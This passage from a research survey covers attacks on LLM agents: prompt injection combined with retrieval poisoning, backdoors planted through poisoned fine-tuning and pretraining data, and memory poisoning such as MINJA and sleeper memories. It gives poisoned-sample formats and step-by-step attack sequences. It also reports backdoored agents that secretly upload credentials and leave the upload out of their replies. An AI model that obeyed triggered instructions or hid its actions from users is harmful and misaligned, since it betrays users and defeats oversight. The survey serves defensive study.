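The average combined rate is about five percentage points above the prediction that assumes the attacks succeed independently. The wording of the attacks may explain the gap. The mixed attack used only one style of injection, which combines several tricks, while the separate rates cover five styles, some of them weaker. In the study's defence tests, direct injection succeeded against undefended agents 78.4% of the time and indirect injection 28.0% of the time. Using each model's rates from those tests raises the prediction to 84.4%, almost exactly the measured 84.3%.

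On average, the mixed attack in Agent Security Bench looks like three separate chances to make the agent use the same tool. In PIDP-Attack, by contrast, the planted passages depend on the suffix to be retrieved. Most of the success in Agent Security Bench also came from direct injection, which an outsider who can only edit web pages or documents can't carry out.

With no attack, these agents completed an average of 29% of their tasks, and Mixtral completed none. Mixtral's 54.8% therefore measures how often the model used one named tool, and is weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave.

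### Tests on newer models

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents running on 18 models would install malware that gave an attacker control of the computer. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each agent could run commands in a terminal. The attack counted as successful only if the malware ran and connected back to the attacker's machine, which is a much stricter test than checking the agent's answer for a particular string.

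They tested three routes separately:

- Direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models.
- With poisoned retrieval, the instruction was hidden in a document in the agent's store, as white text on a white background. This worked on 15 models.
- In the third test, one agent read a poisoned document and asked a second agent to run the command. This worked on all 18.

No test combined direct injection with poisoned retrieval. The combination would probably have added little by this measure, because direct injection also worked on every model that the hidden document compromised. The document contained an instruction and no false facts, so poisoned retrieval here amounts to indirect prompt injection through a document store.

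A model counted as vulnerable if any of six versions of the attack worked. If each version had an independent 20% chance of working, a model would count as vulnerable about 74% of the time. The figures of 94%, 83% and 100% are shares of models, so they don't show how often a single attempt would succeed. Lupinacci and colleagues also put each hidden instruction in the same passage as ordinary text to make the agent more likely to retrieve it.

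All 15 models that ran the malware from a poisoned document also answered the user's question correctly, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. Under direct injection, five models recognised the request as malicious but carried it out anyway.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude from the third test that models trust requests from other agents more than requests from people. That may be true, but the second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. The change in instructions could explain some of the extra compliance.

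An attacker can also put both parts in one document, which removes the need to intercept the user's question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests a document with one fragment that gets the retriever to return it and another that instructs the model to give a fixed reply. In the supplier example, the document would be a forged notice that ranks well in searches for Halden's bank details and contains instructions for what the agent should do with them.

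The study planted one document per test, across 11 models and 11 datasets, and the target reply was again "yes". It counted a success only if the system had not given that reply with a clean store, which avoids the weakness in PIDP's HotpotQA results. The paper concludes that retrieval is the main obstacle to the attack, because nearly any model followed the instruction once the document was retrieved. A variant of the attack replaces the instruction with misinformation about a specific question.

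*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 poisoning scenarios on more recent models in a question-answering system without agents. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. With so few scenarios, a difference of one or two between models means little, but Llama 4 appears considerably more vulnerable than the others.

If retrieval is the main obstacle, agents may be more exposed than systems that search only once. *SoK* points out that every new search gives an agent another chance to encounter planted content. The attacker still has to tailor passages to the store. In a small test in *Semantic Chameleon*, the retriever returned all three attacks optimised for the collection it was searching, but none of the three carried over from a different collection.

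## Experiments that poison training data and inject instructions later

PIDP-Attack works only if the false passages are in the document store when the user asks a question. An attacker who poisons a model's training data can do so months earlier, and later needs only to get a marked instruction into the model's input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built AgentPoison.

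### How poisoned samples teach a model to obey a marker

The attack targets fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on requests paired with good answers. The attacker adds some samples to the training data but does not control the training method or the finished model. He might poison a small part of a large, useful dataset and publish it on an open platform, or take paid work labelling data and submit poisoned samples.

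A normal sample pairs a request, s₁, with its answer. The input of a poisoned sample has the form

s₁ ⊕ t ⊕ s₂ ⊕ t ⊕ s₁,

where s₂ is a second request, t is a short trigger phrase and ⊕ joins the pieces of text. The answer in the sample responds to s₂ and ignores s₁. Repeating s₁ at the end teaches the model to ignore what comes after the marked request as well as what comes before it. Both requests are harmless, so someone checking the dataset for dangerous content would find none.

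After enough of these samples, the model learns to do whatever is written between two copies of the trigger. Let s be the user's instruction, sʲ the injected one, and X_t the set of inputs whose data contains sʲ together with the trigger. The attacker wants a model M that behaves as follows:

M(x) = response to sʲ, if x ∈ X_t
M(x) = response to s, otherwise.

The attacker can choose the injected instruction sʲ after poisoning the data. At the furniture company, he could use marked invoices to instruct the agent to change a bank account one month and forward a contract the next.

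Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100,000 samples, of which 2% (2,000) were poisoned. The poison barely affected the models' general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by no more than 0.5%. They then tried four tasks:

- Phishing: the model answers a question using a document, and an instruction in the document tells it to print a certain web address instead (500 tests).
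- Advertising: the instruction asks for an advertisement for a named company (500 tests).
- General injection: the instruction is a simple quiz question (160 tests).
- Password extraction: the system prompt contains a password and forbids the model to reveal it, and the injected instruction tries to get it out (208 tests).

As in the PIDP-Attack experiments, an attack succeeded if the response contained the text the attacker wanted, and the models had no tools.

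### Results against StruQ and SecAlign

The paper mainly tested whether the backdoor would survive two training methods designed to stop prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. SecAlign also produced the SecAlign-70B model in the paired-email experiment described earlier.

Both methods use examples that put the user's request in one labelled section and the data in another, with an injected instruction at the end of the data. StruQ trains the model to answer the user's request. SecAlign gives the model two answers to compare, a good one (y_w) that responds to the user and a bad one (y_l) that responds to the injection. For each example it minimises

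−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] ).

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely.

Chen and colleagues applied each defence after the poisoned fine-tuning, using about 20,000 examples. These examples included many injected instructions but not the attacker's trigger, so the defences never trained the model to refuse instructions marked with it.

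For comparison, they ran five ordinary injection attacks. The paper calls the generally strongest one "Combined" because it mixes several injection techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and faking a completed answer. It doesn't use poisoned data, so it isn't a combined attack in the sense used here, and the table lists it as "mixed injection." The table gives success rates on the phishing task.

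| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mixed injection | 100% | 25.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Backdoor and injection | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed injection | 52.6% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Backdoor and injection | 100% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Mixed injection | 100% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | Backdoor and injection | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |

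SecAlign kept the success rate of every ordinary injection at or below 0.4% on this task, but it made almost no difference to the backdoored version.

Results were similar on the general injection task, where the backdoor succeeded 90% to 99% of the time under either defence. On the advertising task it succeeded every time except against Mistral with SecAlign, where the rate was 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that SecAlign's training examples may have resembled the advertising instructions.

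Password extraction was harder, with the backdoored models revealing the password in 59% to 63% of tests under SecAlign. The best ordinary injection worked about 10% of the time on Qwen and 12% on Llama. On Mistral, an ordinary injection already worked 56% of the time, and the backdoor added only about eight percentage points.

As with PIDP-Attack, a user who reads the answer may notice that something is wrong. In the general injection task without defences, a backdoored model almost never answered the user's own question.

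### How many poisoned samples are enough

In a further test on Qwen2-7B, 500 poisoned samples worked about as well as 2,000. With only 100, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% after StruQ. The total stayed at 100,000 samples, so the test can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data.

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned examples is important for large developers. An attacker who needs a fixed share must add more poison as the dataset grows, but if a fixed number is enough, adding clean data gives little protection.

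Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training data. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

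They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Neither study tested whether the injection backdoor behaves the same way. If it does, a company that fine-tuned on a million clean samples could still be vulnerable to the 500 or 2,000 poisoned samples that worked for Chen and colleagues.

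The 2,000 samples are eight times the 250 documents, but the comparison is rough because the documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and were used in pretraining, while the samples were used in fine-tuning. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than obeying any instruction between two markers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data and whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training.

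### Backdoors planted in agents

Studies of agents suggest that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the behaviour being taught. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, trained a shopping agent on records of completed tasks, including 50 poisoned ones that taught it to buy a particular brand of shoe whenever that brand appeared in its search results. The agent did so in 78% of tests, compared with 7% to 9% for unpoisoned agents. As in an indirect injection, the agent read the trigger while working, but the trigger contained no instruction.

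*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested three points where poison can enter an agent's supply chain: the fine-tuning data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and the environment used in agent training. It reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. Once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year, the researchers' agents made the tool call the user wanted and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this in at least 99.6% of triggered tests. The researchers ran 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned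 samples met that standard, even when poisoned samples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned samples.

Adding more poisoned samples didn't always help the attacker. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored models also made the malicious call without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect.

An attacker who can only post text on the web has a harder job, because the poison must survive all the training that turns a text predictor into an agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's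 site.

The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would plant in material the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was a company's name in a file path, which a user's own request might contain. The rare string, which requires an injection, was much less effective. After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 10.5% of prompts with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

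The poison worked much better when it stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, than when it showed example conversations. With the file path, example conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats a rule stated in prose as a fact, while clean training easily overwrites a response pattern learned from examples.

| Study | Behaviour | Amount of poison | Result |
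|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Produce gibberish | 250 documents | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Yang and colleagues | Buy a chosen brand | 50 task records | 78% |
| Chen and colleagues | Obey any marked instruction | 500 samples | About the same as with 2,000 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Add a hidden tool call | About 1,000 samples | Often at least 90% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Run a download command | 2,500 documents | 1.4% over 32 attempts |
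| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Run a download command | About 500,000 documents | 10.5% over 32 attempts |

The 1.4% comes from a single training run. The number of poisoned samples needed differs across these cases, even if the number for any one behaviour stays roughly constant as the clean data grows.

### Why normal tests of wariness miss the backdoor

A backdoored model can reject ordinary injections and still obey one that contains its trigger. Suppose the furniture company tests its agent with 1,000 fake invoices containing instructions to change a bank account, and the agent rejects them all. The test is good evidence that the agent will reject similar invoices, but it provides no evidence about an invoice containing a trigger the company doesn't know about.

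The agents that Hu and colleagues trained produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples when given the same tasks without the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the real trigger, the models usually still refused harmful requests. So a tester who guessed something close to the trigger would probably see normal behaviour.

An agent's account of its own work may not help either. In *SilentCall*, no reply mentioned the credential upload under the standard settings. The original model, when shown the same upload in its history, mentioned it in more than 90% of responses. The poisoned training had paired the upload with replies that left it out, and the agents learned to do the same.

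None of these studies asked a model to rate the text it was reading, so they don't show whether a triggered model detects anything suspicious that it doesn't report. The backdoor may leave other safeguards in place. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a marked instruction told the models to insult the user, and Qwen did so but Llama declined.

Some poisoning is easier to find because it also makes the model more likely to follow ordinary injections. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) poisoned the examples that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. Poisoning 10% of one such dataset raised the success rate of an ordinary mixed injection against Llama-3-8B-Instruct by an average of 33 percentage points. General ability tests didn't reveal the change, but a test with ordinary injections could.

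A tester with access to the weights can also raise the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a language model uses in choosing each token. Pallakonda and colleagues raised it far above normal and found that the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts that lacked the trigger. A model trained without the poison never made it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers already knew which call to look for, while a real tester would have to recognise it as malicious.

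### Access, model size and removal

The attacker must get poison into the training data of a model that someone later deploys, and then get a marked instruction to that model. PIDP-Attack also needs two kinds of access, but its attacker can see which system he is attacking. Someone who uploads a poisoned dataset may wait months without knowing who has used it. Companies that fine-tune on public or purchased data are the more likely victims, since large developers usually curate their later training data privately.

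All the models in the injection experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and it's unclear whether frontier models would be more or less vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, with success on the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, but nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale. Current frontier models' resistance to ordinary injections, covered in a later section, is little evidence of how they would respond to a trigger.

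A developer could try to filter out poisoned samples before training. Chen and colleagues tested two filters based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The first removes the samples with the highest perplexity. But repeating the original request gave the poisoned samples lower perplexity than clean ones, so this filter would discard clean samples first. The second looks for words whose removal greatly lowers perplexity, but the trigger had too small an effect to stand out. A filter for requests repeated at both ends of a sample might have done better, although an attacker could change the format.

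Fine-mixing, a technique meant to remove a backdoor after training, replaces many of the model's parameters with those of a clean version and then trains the combined model on clean data. It reduced the phishing attack's success rate to 0% on Llama, 37% on Mistral and 71% on Qwen. On the advertising task, the success rate stayed at 50% on Llama and above 90% on the other two models.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, report much better results with a different method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This can weaken the attacker's backdoor too, because the two seem to rely on similar changes inside the model. The researchers measured these changes at each layer ℓ as

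TAC_ℓ(t) = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with trigger t) − h_ℓ(x)],

where h_ℓ is the model's internal activity. For two backdoors of the same type, these averages pointed in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means an identical direction.

The main tests used backdoors that made 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answer harmful requests. The unknown triggers worked 55% to 93% of the time before treatment and 0% to 7% afterwards. Simply training Llama to refuse harmful requests left success rates of 24% to 88%. The treatment lowered Mistral's score for helpful answers from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

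The defender needs to know what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what triggers it. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test backdoors designed to avoid the defence. Their tests covered harmful requests, insults and mathematical reasoning, so it is unknown whether the method would remove a backdoor that makes a model obey marked instructions. To try it, a defender would first have to suspect that kind of backdoor.

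## Experiments in which an injected instruction poisons the agent's memory

An attacker can poison an agent's memory after the model is deployed, when it is too late to poison the training data. The brochure that led the accounts agent to save a false note about Halden is an example.

### How planted text becomes the agent's own note

The security company Forcepoint has published a threat model for this kind of attack, which Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, calls persistent memory poisoning. The company's example is a travel assistant, and ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes the steps:

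1. The attacker publishes a web page about emergency travel bookings, with extra text that human visitors can't see.
2. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page, and another program turns all of its text, hidden and visible, into plain text.
3. The assistant saves the attacker's claim about a booking provider as a useful fact.
4. The user later asks for travel advice. The assistant retrieves the note and recommends the fake provider.

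Evidence of the attack disappears along the way. The text extractor drops the formatting that hid the claim from human readers, and the assistant saves the note without the rest of the page. By the last step, the assistant has one short statement among many true ones, and it may have no record that the statement came from a stranger's website.

Some notation from Pulipaka and colleagues makes the loss precise. Let M be the memory, U the input in the first session, including the planted document, and U′ the input in a later session. A writing step W adds notes to the memory, a retrieval step R selects some of them, and the model G produces the answer y:

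M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)
y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The document is part of U but not of U′, so it can affect the later answer only through the note.

An agent therefore needs to be suspicious both when it decides what to save and when it retrieves a note. When saving, it can still see that a brochure is telling it what to remember, which is odd in itself. At retrieval, it has only the note's wording, its other notes and any record of the source. A genuine note that Halden has changed banks could have the same wording as a false one. If nothing else distinguishes them, the theorem about indistinguishable situations applies.

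In some systems, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to save, so it could save a claim that the agent had ignored.

The saved note also may not resemble the planted text, because a memory system may summarise or rewrite what it stores. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the attack needs only the meaning to survive. But *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, found that summarising text or splitting it into separate facts weakened the poison, and that memory systems that kept text intact were the most vulnerable.

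Deleting a false note may not be enough either, because the agent may have written other notes based on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore counts sessions that retrieve the original poison separately from those that retrieve it from other entries.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each stage of this process on six models from 2026. They used one language model to write a reusable template for the planted instruction and another to explain why some versions failed. The finished template could carry any false memory and fit into documents the attack had not used before.

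The attacker can also reword the false memory so that later searches find it. Given likely future requests q₁, …, qₙ, he looks for a wording m with the same meaning that maximises

(1/n) Σ sim(e(m), e(qᵢ)),

where e places a text by its meaning, as a retriever does, and sim measures closeness. He needs to guess the topic of future requests but not see them.

The tests of whether assistants saved false memories used 700 pairs of documents and memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as how to handle files. The table covers assistants that control their own memory, and its last column shows how often they acted on a false memory after retrieving it for a related request. "Fake review" is a simpler attack that puts the false memory in an invented user review.

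| Model | Saved preference, fake review | Saved preference, optimised text | Saved action, optimised text | Acted on retrieved action note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

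Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of why caution when saving notes isn't enough. It rarely saved a false note about actions, and it refused explicitly more often than the other models, which tended to ignore failed attacks without comment. But when the researchers placed such notes in its memory, it acted on 60% of those it retrieved. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that false notes work best when they look like useful background to the task, because the model can follow them while appearing to do what the user asked.

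The 60–89% range in the last column, which the paper's abstract highlights, excludes failures to save or retrieve the note. Over the whole sequence, with a memory manager selecting the notes, the attack succeeded in 3.0–66.0% of action tests and 41.0–73.9% of preference tests when the later request was related to the false memory. When the request was unrelated, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. A false note about Halden's bank would be dangerous mainly when someone wants to pay Halden, but the attacker only needs it to work then.

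The software around a model affected the results too. GPT-5.5 saved false memories almost every time when its documents and memory tools were set up like ChatGPT's, but less often in setups modelled on Claude or Gemini. With an outside memory manager, its rate of saving false preferences fell from 99.8% to 75.0%.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that these attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would succeed.

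Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside content had little effect on some models, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false preferences. More carefully optimised instructions cut Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted the injected text to those instructions.

In models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, simple classifiers used that activity to separate poisoned documents from clean ones, with AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.99. This is promising for an outside detector, but it isn't evidence that the models were suspicious of the documents.

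### MINJA and the effect of genuine records

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents that keep one memory for all their users. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker can't change other users' requests and, unlike the attacker in *AgentPoison*, can't edit the memory directly.

These agents store past requests along with their own reasoning and consult similar ones as examples. Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's records when someone asks about patient A. The attack has four steps:

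1. He asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and stores the question with its reasoning.
3. He asks similar questions, leaving out more of the claim each time. The agent keeps making the same substitution because its stored examples do.
4. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about A paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and imitates it.

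By the end, the attacker has removed the injected instruction from the question, so someone checking the stored record would have to notice that the agent's own reasoning was wrong.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents on medical records, online shopping and general knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests planted a bad record, and 76.8% of later requests from victims produced the attacker's reasoning. Later papers often report these results as "over 95%" and "over 70%". The first rate exceeded 95% in all six combinations of agent, data and model, but the second exceeded 70% in only three. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

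The attack rate already includes the effect of failed planting attempts, because the researchers submitted all the attacker's requests, whether or not each one planted a record, and then tested separate requests from victims. Multiplying the attack rate by the planting rate would therefore count those failures twice.

The attack also faced little competition from genuine records. In the main tests, other users made 30 or 50 ordinary requests, none of which concerned the victim's patient or product. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100 in a separate test, the attack rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient records but stayed above 80% for medication and shopping.

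Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a memory poisoning attack on a health-record agent, using two small models. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim's patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

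The two models resisted for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records mostly kept the poison from being retrieved. Llama almost always received the poison but followed the correct examples instead. When the system retrieved ten records rather than three, the attack rates rose to 38% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems would be much harder to attack because they hold far more records. That seems plausible for a patient with a long history, but less so for a new one. Their test covered only one pair of patients and one question. The attacker made two to four requests, compared with 10 or 15 for each target in the MINJA experiments. The agent searched its memory for questions that could be turned into the new one with the fewest character changes, which favours records containing the same patient number.

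Other attacks may depend on unrealistic conditions too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack through web pages had to store the same text in memory hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it.

Both MINJA studies also tried using language models to detect the poison. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might be risky. It caught 123 of 135 malicious requests about patient records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it flagged no harmless requests but caught only 53 of 135 malicious ones.

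Sunil and colleagues used the model to help assign each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted memory had a score of exactly 1. A second filter at retrieval used the same scores, so it would not have removed any of the 54. To catch them, it would have needed evidence that the first filter lacked or misread.

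### When the false note contains no instruction

Screening is even harder when the poison is just a false statement. Karunanidhi tested this in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) on Aegis, a memory system made by his own company. He used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering from 15 retrieved memories.

In a false-data attack, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer to each of 120 questions, along with three short exchanges that repeated it. One wrong answer misstated the number of playlists in a user's music account. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all memories and reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

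Karunanidhi calls this the weakest attack of its kind that he could construct, because nobody optimised the wording against the search system. But whoever wrote the false exchanges knew the exact questions and their true answers, and reused the questions' key words. The false exchanges made up 20% of the retrieved memories, or three out of 15, so typically all three reached the model. An attacker who had to guess the questions would probably do less damage.

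Aegis screens each memory before saving it, and it refused none of the 360. The same screen caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections, so it wasn't a bad detector in general. (The paper's abstract pairs that figure with a 1.5% false-alarm rate on harmless text containing suspicious words, but the version that caught 83.2% had a 3.5% rate.) A screen that reads only the text can't detect a sentence whose only flaw is that it's false.

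That leaves provenance. Aegis labels memories by the channel they came through and uses the label when it ranks search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, a memory's score is

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. An untrusted memory outranks a conversation with the user if its lead in similarity is greater than

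0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With Aegis's default weights (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), this threshold is 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because they echoed the questions, so the defence made almost no difference, and accuracy was 31.7%. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increased the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%, still far below the 85.0% without an attack.

The stronger setting had a serious drawback because it also blocked true memories. Karunanidhi ran another test with no poison, in which the memories containing the true answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the system never retrieved those memories. The memory system caused the model to over-abstain and answer that it didn't know in 96.2% of cases. At the furniture company, a genuine letter from Halden about a new bank account would arrive by email, so this setting could hide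 it permanently.

He proposes limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources, rather than lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this. His results also assume that the labels are correct. If an agent reads a web page and writes its own summary, a carelessly designed system may label the summary as the agent's own work and trust the attacker's claim more than it would have trusted the page.

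Forcepoint also proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user has confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Wording meant to control future behaviour raises the score, as does anything about payments or bank details. A new memory that contradicts an old one is held until the user confirms it. In the Halden case, that would at least prompt the clerk to check the new account, even if the note contained no instruction.

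### Delayed effects and a commercial demonstration

Memory poisoning is harder to test for when the harm comes later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a co-author examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, covering four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, the co-author explains that slow drift and backdoor triggers could pass tests that examined each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

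The number of sequences doesn't show how often the attacks worked, and the article gives no success rates. The number is better evidence about how to test agents. If the accounts agent behaves normally on the day it reads a poisoned brochure, that is weak evidence that it will behave normally when Halden's next invoice arrives.

In 2025, Jay Chen and Royce Lu of Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a memory attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. A malicious web page corrupted the agent's memory, and the agent could then leak conversation history without the user's knowledge, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. One demonstration shows that an attack is possible on a commercial platform, but it can't show how reliable the attack is or how a differently configured agent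 would respond. (A later section covers memory manipulation found in the wild.)

Attacks through outside content may be the larger concern for agents whose users don't share a memory. *MemPoison* found that false records consistently did more damage when they came from tool outputs or other agents than when they came from a user's own input.

### Why AgentKillChain found so few unsafe responses

O'Connor (2026), in *AgentKillChain*, reports much lower rates. He ran 40 attack scenarios once each on 45 models, and only 25 of the 1,800 runs, or 1.39%, produced any sign of unsafe behaviour. The category with the highest rate, 7.11%, was attacks meant to make the agent use a tool dangerously. The category closest to sleeper memory poisoning produced no signs of unsafe behaviour in 225 runs.

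The choice of models can't explain most of the gap, because three models appear in both this study and the one by Pulipaka and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced no unsafe signals in O'Connor's scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced them in 7.5%. The same three models saved 88.6% to 96.2% of the false preferences in the sleeper experiments.

The attack texts differed much more. O'Connor used public texts and didn't revise them when they failed. Many of them openly asked for things like the agent's hidden instructions. The sleeper experiments show how much the text can matter, since GPT-5.4 saved 3.0% of false preferences with the fake review and 99.4% with the optimised text. Optimised wording made less difference for DeepSeek, which already saved 79.0% with the fake review, so the use of fixed texts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

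The studies also defined a successful attack differently. AgentKillChain used automatic rules to look for signs such as an unsafe tool call or a leaked secret, so an agent that quietly remembered a false preference and recommended the wrong company would probably have passed. But an agent failed if it only proposed an unsafe tool call, whereas *MemSecBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the whole sequence occurs, from the saved note to the intended harm.

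The 225 runs without an unsafe signal are also limited evidence, because some covered only the planting of the memory or the dormant period, before a stored instruction had the chance to do harm. O'Connor used a simplified memory rather than a full search system, and he cautions against treating the result as evidence that long-term memory is safe.

His result is still useful evidence about crude attacks. Someone who copies a well-known injection into a web page will probably fail against most of these models. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can test dozens of versions on a copy of the agent before planting the best one.

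## Experiments in which agents fail to notice false data

Several experiments from 2026 test only the data half of a combined attack by giving a model false information without an injected instruction. A model that resisted every injection could therefore still fail them. The results show how readily models accept false data, but not how often combined attacks succeed.

### False entries in a code database

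*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that query a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. Software companies use these graphs to map their code, with a node for each function and an edge wherever one function calls another. An agent can then trace how a request travels through a program without reading its code.

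Let G be the graph, T the tool that queries it and A the agent. The agent's conclusion is

C = A(T(G)).

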